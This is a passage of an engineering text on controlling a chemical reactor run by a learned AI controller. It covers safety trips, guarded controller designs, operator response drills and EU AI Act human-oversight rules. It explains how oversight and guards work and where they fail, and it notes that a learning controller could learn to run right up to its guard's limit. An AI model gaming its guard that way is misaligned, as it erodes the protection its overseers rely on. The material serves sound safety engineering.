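The safety integrity levels in the last column are the IEC's grades for trips, from 1 to 4, each about ten times as reliable as the one before. If the company replaced the controller and left the trip unchanged, a trip that used to be reliable enough could now need to be five times as reliable.

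More frequent testing may not be enough to cut the chance that the trip fails when needed from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. Suppose the trip develops a fault once in 60 years that only a test reveals. With a test every year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the chance that the trip is faulty when the reactor needs it is 1/60 × 1/2, or 1 in 120. Five tests a year would bring this to 1 in 600. But if each test puts the trip out of service for two hours while the reactor runs, five tests add ten hours a year without protection, and the overall chance that the trip is unavailable is about 1 in 360. Testing even more often doesn't help, because the extra downtime cancels the benefit. The company would have to stop the reactor for every test or install extra sensors and valves. A corrected table published by AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, describes highly reliable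 trips as typically having several sensors, logic channels and final elements (the valves or other devices that act on the process).

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. As with the heated tank, one shared thermometer can defeat several layers. If it sticks at a low reading, the learned controller cuts the cooling and the trip doesn't act, which leaves only the relief device. If this happens once in 50 years, the vessel bursts 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year, 20 times the target, however good the rest of the trip is. IEC forbids sharing a device like this unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

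### How much credit normal control can have

Under the 2003 edition, designers have to assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for normal control, or about one in 11 years, unless the controller itself conforms to the standard. The 0.1 a year in the example is therefore close to the lowest rate they can use for an ordinary controller. A supplier might claim that its learned controller fails dangerously only once in 500 years, but designers can't use that figure unless the controller conforms.

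Designers who count normal control as a layer of protection may not claim that it reduces risk by a factor of 10 or more. The 2003 edition is no longer current (BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the British version of the 2016 text), but the limit still seems to apply. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, describes a limit of 10 under newer clause numbers, and a limit of two credits for normal control in any one accident scenario.

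The rules are strict about controllers because good evidence takes a long time to collect. By the rule of thumb that applied at Yokkaichi, a company would need about 30 years without a cooling failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year. It can find out much sooner that the rate is too high. The chance of two or more failures in the first two years is about 2% if the true rate is 0.1 a year, but 26% if it is 0.5. It would be sensible to require engineers to redo the calculations after two cooling failures within two years.

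### Ten minutes of work in eight minutes

On the intervention view, control depends on whether the operator can step in before the vessel bursts. Suppose an alarm sounds the moment the water stops. The operator takes 2 minutes to notice it, 5 to diagnose the problem and 3 to act, a total of 10 minutes, but the vessel bursts after 8. The designers therefore no longer credit the operator as a safeguard, and the trip must meet the stricter limit of 1 in 100, or 1 in 500 with the learned controller.

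The inhibitor needs 2 minutes to work, so the operator has 6 of the 8 minutes to act. If the only alarm were a temperature alarm at 90 °C, it would sound 3 minutes after the water stopped and leave the operator just 3 minutes.

The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group, which industry and regulators set up after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, took a similar approach to petrol tanks. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* divides the operator's response into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. All four have to fit between the alarm and the point of no return. It tells designers to consider the slowest likely response, including from a new operator or an experienced one who has never seen the alarm before. Even when there is enough time, designers can't assume that an ordinary alarm and the operator together will fail less often than 1 time in 10.

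In the group's worked examples, response time depends on the site. One example allows 5 minutes from the alarm to a complete stop. In another, a company uses 10 minutes for all its tanks, a cautious figure based on timed emergency exercises. The reactor's 6 minutes would be barely enough for a 5-minute response and too short for a 10-minute one, so designers who guessed instead of timing their own operators could easily get the credit wrong.

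The company could try to regain the credit by fitting a dedicated alarm, with a written instruction to press one button whenever it sounds. Diagnosis might then take seconds. But if the right response is always the same, the operator adds no judgement, and an automatic system can do it faster. The money might be better spent on slowing the accident down. Keeping less unreacted material in the vessel at any one time would reduce output, but the process safety time might then be 25 minutes, which would easily allow for a 10-minute response.

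Withdrawing the credit doesn't mean taking away the button. IEC normally requires a manual way to operate the trip's valves that bypasses its logic. An operator who happens to be quick may save the vessel, but the company can't count on it. To test the requirement, managers could run unannounced drills on every shift, with the learned controller frozen, and compare the slowest time with the 6 minutes available. (If the same person both approves the controller's targets and answers the alarm, the arithmetic should count that person only once, a rule that teaching slides from Purdue University apply to operators generally.)

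### The nuclear 30-minute rule

Nuclear engineers often assume in their safety analyses that operators do nothing useful for the first 30 minutes after an accident begins, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe until then. Under this rule, a safety analysis could not count on the operator of the chemical reactor, or on the operator of the heated tank, even though the tank operator had 29 minutes and needed only 14.

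Published standards allow people a larger role than this suggests. KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), an early edition of Germany's standard for reactor protection systems, defines a class of alarm that requires staff to start a protective action within a set time.

US regulators identified the need for a time criterion in 1978, according to NRC's *Item B-17*. At some reactors then, operators had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from injecting water to recirculating it after a pipe broke. How long they had to do this depended on the size of the break, which makes it hard to choose one figure for every accident.

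The American standard on the subject is ANSI/ANS-58.8. An earlier edition set minimum times that a plant's design had to provide before analysts could take credit for an operator's action, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. These times were not intended as estimates of how fast operators respond. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time requirements for manual actions.

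A fixed figure is easy to audit, and a design team that is short of money can't argue it down. But it can be far too pessimistic for a mild event that gives operators plenty of warning. For a process as fast as this reactor, both approaches lead to an automatic trip.

### What the operator must be able to state

The understanding-and-assent view needs something an auditor can check. "The operator understands the controller" is too vague, but a company could require the operator on duty to answer four questions without looking at the controller's own display:

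1. What is the temperature, and is it rising or falling?
2. What target is the controller working towards?
3. Which of today's conditions, if any, are close to the edge of what the engineers tested?
4. How do you switch the controller off, and what takes over when you do?

A supervisor could cover the display at a random moment in each shift, allow a minute for the answers, and check them against an independent thermometer and the test records.

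A proposed change needs its own set of questions. The Finnish trade publication ETN quotes Timo Lindfors, who runs the networking business of the IT company Advania, as saying that industrial customers want to know what an AI is about to do, why, and what the risks are. He considers it especially important that the AI present a plan for undoing a change before making it. He expects companies to give AI narrow tasks at first and widen the limits as it proves reliable. Lindfors was talking about data networks, and he sells services for them, but a plan for undoing a change would be just as useful before someone raises a reactor's temperature.

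### What people approve, and what ends the approval

The company then has to divide the controller's possible actions by the kind of approval they need.

| Change | Approval |
|---|---|
| Water valve anywhere from 20% to 90% open | In advance, by a process engineer |
| Temperature target moved by up to 1 °C | In advance, by a process engineer |
| Temperature target moved by more than 1 °C | Each time, by the operator |
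| New product or new supplier of raw material | Each time, by a process engineer, after tests |
| Trip temperature, or any limit in this table | Each time, by the safety engineers. The controller has no access |

The advance approvals end when someone updates the model, when the inputs move outside the tested range, or when the reactor has its second cooling failure in two years. Engineers could test this by loading a model with a different version number, or feeding in a reading outside the range, and checking whether the learned controller loses its authority.

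The tested range is hard to define because conditions that are each familiar, such as cold cooling water and a high feed rate, may be new in combination. If the controller has four inputs and the engineers divide each into ten bands, there are 10,000 combinations. A year of hourly records has only 8,760 entries, so it would miss some combinations even if every hour were different. Real records would miss most of them because a plant spends nearly all its time in a few conditions. The engineers can fill some gaps with simulations and should treat the rest as outside the range.

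Asking for more approvals can also cause accidents. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of a weekly task that somebody gets wrong 1 time in 100, which produces 0.52 errors a year. If the task were typing in the reactor's new temperature target, and each error led to overheating, the approvals alone would create as many demands on the trip as all other causes combined.

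Adding a second person doesn't necessarily fix this. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* tells analysts to ask why a checker would spot an error that the first person missed. If both people look only at the learned controller's forecast, there is no good reason to expect the checker to catch the error, and the second check deserves no credit. The checker needs another source of information, such as a separate heat calculation.

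### A simple controller that can take over

When an approval ends, something still has to cool the reactor. In a *guarded architecture*, a complex controller runs the process as long as it stays in a region from which a simple, verified controller could recover. Software engineers also know this as a simplex or runtime-assurance design. It has three parts:

- the learned controller, which normally moves the water valve
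- a simple controller with a fixed rule, such as "open the valve fully above 85 °C"
- a guard, which decides which of them is in charge

Suppose engineers have shown that after the simple controller takes over, the temperature keeps rising at its current rate for at most one minute and then falls. They can show this because the simple controller has one rule, which they can check at every feed rate and water temperature the plant allows. The thermometer may be wrong by 2 °C, and the trip acts at 100 °C. The guard therefore hands over as soon as

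temperature + (rise per minute × 1 minute) + 2 ≥ 100

If the temperature is rising by 5 °C a minute, the simple controller takes over at 93 °C. If it is rising by 1 °C a minute, the learned controller can continue until 97 °C. The guard makes this check every second, and the check does not depend on why the learned controller set the valve where it did. The guard also switches to the simple controller when the inputs leave the tested range or the model's version number changes.

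The guard can't help when the water supply fails, because opening a valve on an empty pipe cools nothing. The trip must still handle those failures alone. The learned controller causes the other 0.4 of the 0.5 cooling failures a year. If the guard stops nine out of ten of these, 0.04 a year remain, and the total falls to 0.14. The trip is then allowed to fail 1 time in 140 instead of 1 in 500.

To earn that credit, the guard and simple controller need their own thermometer and water valve, in parallel with the first. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* calls for separate sensors and final elements before designers credit more than one control function, because operating experience shows that these parts fail most often. The backup must also be a different controller. Kenexis warns that a control system with a second computer on hot standby isn't redundant for this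 purpose. A second copy of the learned network would be even worse, because it would probably make the same mistake at the same time.

If the guard returned control as soon as the temperature fell, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes and wear out the valves. It is safer to wait for an operator to approve the return, and the learned controller should start from the current valve position so that the transfer doesn't disturb the process. ISO/IEC's advice to reduce uncertainty on both sides of a control transfer applies here. If the network is still learning, the engineers should also penalize every takeover in training. Otherwise the network could learn to run right up to the guard's limit, because the guard prevents the consequences.

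The 1985 German KTA standard distinguishes ordinary protective actions from a *Schutzbegrenzung*, or protective limitation, which brings a reading back to a value at which normal operation may continue. The simple controller does the same for the chemical reactor, and the production line keeps running.

The idea also fits more recent guidance on AI. In its short account of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) mentions using non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

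### Four ways to divide decisions between people and machines

Sharma and Pursiainen, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, propose four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure. In *fully automated* operation, the system acts without routine human involvement, within constraints people set beforehand. A *human on the loop* supervises the system and can override it. A *human in the loop* has to approve an action before it happens. A *human in command* sets the goals, the safety limits and the rules for when to escalate.

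The choice depends mainly on how fast the decision must be and how bad a mistake would be, though they also mention task complexity, the operator's mental workload and legal requirements. For the reactor, the division could look like this:

| Decision | Time available | What a mistake could cause | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the water valve within its approved range | Seconds | The guard or the trip has to act | Fully automated |
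| Trip the reactor at 100 °C | One minute | A burst vessel | Fully automated |
| Return to the simple controller because the learned one is behaving oddly | Minutes to hours | A wasted batch | Human on the loop |
| Restart after a trip | Hours | A second runaway | Human in the loop |
| Accept a new version of the model | Days | More demands on the trip | Human in the loop |
| Set the trip temperature and the controller's limits | Weeks | Every later decision rests on a bad limit | Human in command |

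Sharma and Pursiainen recommend automation when people are physically too slow, and a human in the loop when an error could cause major harm. A trip meets both conditions, so the two recommendations conflict. It has to act automatically because people are too slow, but they give their approval in advance by choosing the trip temperature. Sharma and Pursiainen would probably agree, since their own example of full automation, balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds to prevent a cascade of failures, is just as serious.

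A human on the loop is also easy to overrate. The operator supervising the reactor may well notice that the learned controller is wasting water, but can't be relied on to stop a runaway in 6 minutes. The mode only describes who may intervene, so the plant needs a timed test to show whether they will succeed. Sharma and Pursiainen offer a conceptual framework without experiments. They don't give thresholds for "fast" or "severe", so each plant has to set its own.

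### Actions that nobody can take back

If "loss of control" covers only failures that are hard to reverse, the designers should look for actions that the plant can't undo. Somebody can close the water valve in seconds if the learned controller opens it too far, but nobody can remove excess catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. The designers could let the learned controller take an action on its own only if the simple controller can cancel its effect within two minutes. Adding catalyst would then need a person's approval, even though the usual dose is harmless.

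The design should also limit how long recovery takes after a trip. For example, the reactor might have to cool below 60 °C within 30 minutes and stay stable for 24 hours without outside power. Engineers can test recovery with a charge of raw material too small to burst the vessel even if everything failed. A runaway with a full charge is too dangerous to stage, so the remaining evidence has to come from calculation.

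### Where the requirements conflict

The trip temperature is a compromise between missed trips and false ones. At 90 °C the trip would act two minutes earlier, but if normal operation reaches 88 °C on hot days, small disturbances would often set it off. Each false trip ruins a batch and leads to a restart, which has its own hazards. This is why IEC asks designers to state how many false trips they will tolerate.

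A false trip can also weaken another layer of protection. KTA calls a protective action, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor, unambiguously safety-directed if triggering it by mistake can't prevent any other protective action. The inhibitor would fail this test if it thickened the mixture enough to clog the relief line. The designers would then need a different inhibitor or a wider pipe.

The ability to intervene, which some people use to judge control, can also conflict with safe limits. If operators could override everything, including the trip, one who misread the situation could disable the last automatic protection. For tank overfill protection, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* allows overrides on a trip's inputs only where designers can justify them, and advises against any override on its outputs. In the reactor, the operator can always start a shutdown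 but never block one, and nobody can hold the inhibitor valve shut. A technician can bypass a faulty thermometer, but only for a limited time and under a written procedure.

The restrictions also cost money. Suppose the learned controller saves $60,000 a year in cooling. Without a guard, the company needs the 1-in-500 trip, which costs $200,000 to install and $20,000 a year to test, so the system takes five years to pay for itself. With a guard, the simple controller runs the reactor 10% of the time, so the saving drops to $54,000. The guard and its extra valve cost $80,000. The existing trip can meet the 1-in-140 figure if the company tests it twice a year, which adds $5,000 a year. The guarded system pays for itself in under two years.

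Designers would usually set the safe limits before making any of these trade-offs. The IEC notes a principle, accepted in many countries, that a company should keep adding protection until the cost is disproportionate to the reduction in risk. On these figures, the guard is easy to justify. If the saving were only $10,000 a year, the company would do better to keep its conventional controller.

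## Human oversight as an engineering requirement and where it fails

The designers of the chemical reactor could quantify nearly all their requirements, such as 6 minutes for the trip to act or one failure in 140 demands. *Human oversight*, the principle that people must be able to supervise a system and intervene in it, is much harder to quantify. European law will still require it for many industrial AI systems, so engineers will have to show that their designs comply.

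### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It mainly binds the *provider*, the company that develops a system, though some of the measures fall to the *deployer*, the company that uses it. The text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* reproduces, has five paragraphs:

1. Providers must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with suitable displays and controls.
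2. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse.
3. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds them in where this is technically feasible, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or does both.
4. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".
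5. Before anyone acts on a biometric identification, two people must separately confirm it, with some exceptions.

Paragraph 4 matters most to a plant. The supervisor must be able to:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- (b) stay aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide in any situation not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output
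- (e) intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The only figure in the whole article is the two people in paragraph 5, which concerns identifying people and not running plants.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and changed which industries they apply to directly.

| Where the AI works as a safety component | How the oversight duty applies | From |
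|---|---|---|
| Supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, and road traffic | Article 14, directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment | Article 14, directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through new rules that the Commission must add to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment | Through each sector's own rules | No single date |

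The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" to include AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, and to exclude those that only optimise performance. The reactor's learned controller is hard to classify. The company bought it to save cooling, so a supplier could call it an optimiser. But it also causes cooling failures, some of which could burst the vessel without the trip. Whether its failure "would endanger" anyone depends on whether one counts the trip, which the definition doesn't specify.

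A provider that sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a controller retraining itself every night counts as such a change.

### Machines that change their own rules

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets requirements in Annex III for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning that the machine can change its own rules as it learns. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions.

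The limit on movement is easy to test. Engineers can mark out the space a robot arm may use, let the arm learn for a month, and check that it never leaves. The limit works even if nobody is watching, because it constrains the machine itself. The duty to keep the machine correctable is closer to Article 14. It doesn't specify who corrects the machine, how quickly, or how often the correction must succeed.

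*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide, describes the AI Act's protection for machinery as moved rather than dropped. But for up to 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, a self-learning machine may have to meet that regulation's Annex III but no oversight duty modelled on Article 14 of the AI Act, although most machines need an emergency stop regardless.

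### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies. The guidance is voluntary. It addresses operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment, so it applies to plants that Article 14 may not cover.

The guidance tells operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Companies should decide in advance when to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's output drops below a performance threshold. Operators should learn to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses. The guidance also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

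These are useful instructions, but most of them still need figures. In the guidance's fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures. The AI must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and collecting its data must not use more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. The bandwidth limit is easy to check, but false alarms only have to be "rare", and engineers could disagree about whether three a month meets that requirement.

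### Standards that haven't arrived

European lawmakers expect technical standards to fill in such details. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has officially referenced for a particular law, is presumed to comply with the parts of that law the standard covers.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on human oversight as part of a trustworthiness framework. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) described that framework and an international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, as still in development. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, citing the delay in standards as one reason. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers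 may use the AI Act's standards when those become available. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guideline of more than 30 pages on Article 14.

Functional safety engineers have addressed AI in a separate set of documents. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to turn this material into requirements. Neither document is a harmonised European standard, so following one wouldn't by itself create a legal presumption of conformity. Both also focus more on whether the equipment is safe than on whether a person can supervise it.

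Even a harmonised standard might not settle whether oversight is effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that courts would still have to decide this in a dispute. They warn that, because Article 14 gives so little guidance on the question, the standards bodies could write standards that fail in court.

### What makes a requirement verifiable

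A requirement is verifiable if someone can check it with a finite, affordable procedure that gives two competent assessors the same answer. The table compares a requirement for the reactor's trip with the central phrase of Article 14.

| | "The trip closes the feed within 10 seconds of the temperature reaching 100 °C" | The system "can be effectively overseen" |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | The feed valve closes | A person notices an error, overrides it or stops the system, depending on the reader |
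| Conditions | Any feed rate, with the learned controller's computer on or off | Whenever the system is in use |
| What to measure | Seconds | Not specified |
| What counts as a pass | 10 or fewer | "Effectively" |

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test such a duty. An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether there is a stop button and whether the supervisor has been trained and told about automation bias. This costs little, but a plant could pass even if its operator were asleep. Alternatively, researchers could have supervisors watch the system for a set time and record whether they detect its errors and step in correctly. This experiment measures what the law is meant to ensure, but it is expensive and requires people trained in psychology, and results from one control room may not hold in another.

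Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if a company justifies it only afterwards.

The four conditions already mentioned (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions), which come from Sterz and colleagues, give a better account of what to test. Stopping and overriding, in (d) and (e), mostly concern causal power, while understanding and interpretation, in (a) and (c), concern epistemic access. However, Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input, such as the reading from a stuck thermometer.

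Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight under the four conditions as a matter of degree. They deliberately leave open how much is enough, because a factory robot and a tool that ranks university applicants need different kinds of supervision.

Requiring the same catch rate for every system wouldn't work either. When the controller that proposed hourly set points improved, the operator caught a smaller share of its errors, yet the plant became safer. Since Article 14 is meant to reduce risk, it would make more sense to limit the errors that get through, weighted by the harm they could do. The required catch rate would then depend on how often each controller fails.

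### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the reactor's designers decide that the operator must catch at least 90% of a certain kind of error. They stage the error repeatedly, and the operator catches it every time. If the true success rate were only 90%, the chance of n successes in a row would be

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9ⁿ

If the true success rate is 90%, the chance of 28 successes in 28 trials is 5.2%, and the chance of 29 in 29 is 4.7%. A run of 29 successes therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a claim that the success rate is at least 90%.

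| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator succeeds at least 90% of the time | 29 | 46 |
| The operator succeeds at least 99% of the time | 299 | 473 |

With two unannounced drills a week, 29 trials take about 15 weeks and 299 take nearly three years. Langer and colleagues ask whether a company must test again after each software update or change of staff. If the supplier updated the controller every month and each update restarted the count, the plant would never finish even the 29. For most plants, 90% is probably about as much as drills can show, which is also the usual limit on the credit process engineers give an operator.

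A strict test can also fail good operators. An operator whose true success rate is 95% has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a mistake, and one whose rate is 99% has a 25% chance of failing the test. A test that allows one failure in 46 trials is fairer, because the 99% operator passes it 92% of the time. The company has to choose between these tests before the trials begin. If it runs 29 trials, sees a failure and only then adds 17 more, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

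The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real events. Twenty-nine drills with the best operator on the day shift show very little about how the night shift would perform. Operators also check more carefully when they expect planted errors, so the result probably overstates their everyday performance.

### Processes that outrun the supervisor

Article 14's stop button doesn't help when a failure develops faster than the operator can respond, as the reactor's cooling failure did. A provider could argue that a human response isn't "appropriate and proportionate" for failures this fast, and this is probably the sensible reading. But then the oversight duty adds nothing to the protection the trip provides.

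It would be worse if a provider installed a stop button just to meet the requirement and then relied on the operator. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work, "pseudo-options". They add that time pressure can also remove a supervisor's power to act, for instance if an override is available for only a split second.

CISA advises keeping a person in the loop. Where an AI is actively changing how equipment runs, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. This works only if the thresholds leave the person enough time to act, and CISA doesn't specify how much.

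### Supervisors who read the same instruments

An operator's check is weaker when the operator relies on the same thermometer as the controller, just as an automatic trip is. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error in 1 decision out of 100, and the operator misses 1 error in 10. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous error gets through in 1 decision out of 1,000. A faulty shared thermometer can mislead both at once, so the operator would miss more of the controller's errors.

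Now suppose that half of the controller's errors come from a faulty thermometer that also feeds the operator's display. The operator misses all of those and 1 in 10 of the rest:

0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0055

About 1 in 180 decisions is now dangerous and goes uncaught, which is 5.5 times the rate in the first calculation, even though the operator is no less skilled or attentive.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't expressly require the operator and the controller to have separate instruments. If they share one, a fault in it gives both the same false reading, and an audit of the operator's training wouldn't reveal this problem. A drill would reveal it if the engineers falsified the shared reading. If they falsified only the controller's reading, the drill would test only the easier case, in which the operator's display is still correct.

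Supervisors can lose their independence in other ways too. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a machine's answer first tend to notice information that agrees with it. One remedy is to have supervisors form their own view first, though this takes longer. Sterz and colleagues also warn about conflicts between roles. For example, a shift manager whose bonus depends on production has a reason not to stop a controller that is behaving oddly.

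### Blame for a supervisor who could not have acted

Suppose the reactor's cooling fails, the trip doesn't act, and the vessel bursts after 8 minutes. The operator needed 10 minutes to respond, and nobody on the staff could have done it faster. Investigators find that the stop button worked, that the alarm sounded, and that she had signed a form saying she understood automation bias. Every item on the compliance checklist now looks like evidence that she could have prevented the accident, even though she had too little time.

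The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The company and the supplier benefit from the automation, while the operator takes the blame when it fails.

On Sterz and colleagues' account, this blame is misplaced because a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the power to prevent it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of their own actions. An operator who lacked that power was neither effective nor responsible. They caution that legal responsibility can follow different rules. But the Paris court that convicted Air France and Airbus also looked beyond the pilots.

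Article 14 of the EU AI Act places its duties on companies rather than singling out the operator. Another article requires deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to CISA's guidance, "humans are responsible for functional safety". This is true, but "humans" could mean the designer, the manager who cut the maintenance budget or the person at the panel.

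Fear of blame can also make supervision worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if supervisors have to file a report whenever they override a system, some may let a wrong output stand because they don't think they could justify overriding it. Timed drills would help, because a record showing that no operator could respond within 8 minutes protects the operator as well as the plant.

### When the check itself causes the failure

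On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out much of San Francisco. According to Fortune (2025), about 130,000 homes and businesses lost power. Traffic lights went dark across the city, including on the routes of Waymo's driverless taxis.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car could also ask for a confirmation check before going ahead. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Fortune describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. Waymo suspended the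 service and told its cars to pull over.

Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or staff, but invented figures can illustrate how suddenly a queue like this can form. Suppose ten people each answer a request in 30 seconds, so that together they handle 20 a minute. Cars seldom wait long at 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes. The staff are still answering as quickly and accurately as before, so a company that measured only the quality of their answers wouldn't detect the backlog.

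The staffing was presumably adequate for ordinary days, when cars run into trouble at different times. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, much as one fault in a plant can set off an alarm flood. Waiting for a person is also a poor safe state for a car in the middle of a junction, because the car could block a fire engine.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that supervisors be able to understand, override and stop a system, but it does not limit how many systems one person may supervise. A requirement for a fleet of cars would have to include such a limit. The company could test it by simulating every car requesting help within the same ten minutes and measuring the longest wait.

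Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively. In effect, this made the service safer, or at least less disruptive, by having the cars ask staff less often. Whether that was right depends on how often the staff's answers changed what a car did, and Waymo does not give that figure. If staff corrected a car once in 10,000 requests, removing most of the checks would add little risk, but if they corrected one in 50, it would be dangerous. The account also comes from Waymo itself, which attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage and the disabled traffic lights.

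### What a failure rate leaves out

Defenders of the principle can accept all of this and still object to judging oversight only by how many errors people catch.

Their first reason is authority. Suppose every instrument at the reactor reads normal, but an experienced operator hears a pump making a noise she has never heard before. The automatic trip won't act because no reading has crossed a limit. Somebody has to be entitled to shut down a profitable process on a suspicion, without asking the production manager first. Successful drills can't create that entitlement, but clause (d) of Article 14 supports it by letting a supervisor override the system "in any particular situation".

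The principle also covers events that nobody foresaw. A company can run 299 trials only of faults that somebody has thought of, but it most needs human operators when other faults occur. Crews have saved aircraft from faults that were in no manual, for example. If the company's duty covered only the faults on its list, it would not have to prepare its operators for any others.

The last reason is that somebody should be **answerable**. If a controller floods a town with toxic gas, the residents will want a person to explain why the plant was running that night. Neither a failure rate of one in 100,000 years nor an automatic trip is a substitute for that explanation. To avoid creating a crumple zone, the person who answers should be someone who could have changed the outcome, which will often be a director rather than the operator.

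Safety law has long used vague duties. Since 1974, British employers have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard with no numerical formula. It works tolerably well because decades of inspections, court decisions and published guidance have applied it to particular machines. Sterz and colleagues similarly regard some vagueness as necessary in their own definition, because it lets the definition adapt to different settings.

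This is a good argument for having the principle in law, but a weaker one for going no further, since Article 14 doesn't yet have decades of cases behind it and an engineer with a design due next spring can't wait for them. Auditors can also check authority and answerability, at least in part, by asking whether operators have ever stopped the process on a suspicion and what happened to them afterwards.

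### Rewriting the duty

For the reactor, "the controller can be effectively overseen" could become:

*The learned controller may develop a fault that moves the temperature away from its target by 0.5 °C a minute. The operator on duty, with a normal workload and no warning of the drill, must switch to the simple controller before the temperature has moved 5 °C. The company must show, with 95% confidence, that operators succeed at least 90% of the time.*

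The operator has 10 minutes to respond to a fault, and the company needs either 29 successful drills in a row or 46 drills with only one failure. The drills would have to cover every shift and draw faults at random from an agreed list, and some would have to include a false reading on the shared thermometer. The company would repeat the series after any update that changes how the controller behaves. The guard and the trip would handle faults that need a faster response.

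Each clause of paragraph 4 can have its own version.

| Article 14(4) | A testable version for the reactor | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits | In 29 spot checks, the operator correctly identifies whether today's conditions are within the tested range | Limits that the testers never found |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | The operator rejects at least 90% of planted bad proposals | Vigilance on days when nobody plants errors |
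| (c) Interpret the output | From the display, the operator predicts the controller's next valve movement | Whether the controller is pursuing the right target |
| (d) Override it in any situation | The operator can switch to the simple controller within 10 seconds, with no second approval | Whether managers punish people who do |
| (e) Stop it safely | From any approved operating condition, the stop button brings the reactor to its safe state within 5 minutes | Conditions outside the approved range |

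Very little is lost from (e), because it was already close to an engineering requirement. The loss is greatest in (d), where "in any particular situation" has become only a requirement for a switch that works quickly.

Once a company knows that drills come from a list of 12 faults, it has a strong incentive to train its operators only on those 12. Keeping part of the list secret and changing it each year would help. A 90% pass mark also allows operators to miss one error in ten. That may be acceptable when the guard and the trip back up the operator, but someone could easily apply the same figure to a plant that has neither.

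The company could use the drills as evidence that it meets the vague duty of oversight, but passing them should not replace that duty. Passing every drill would not remove an operator's authority to stop the reactor because of a strange noise, or the company's responsibility for a failure it ought to have foreseen.
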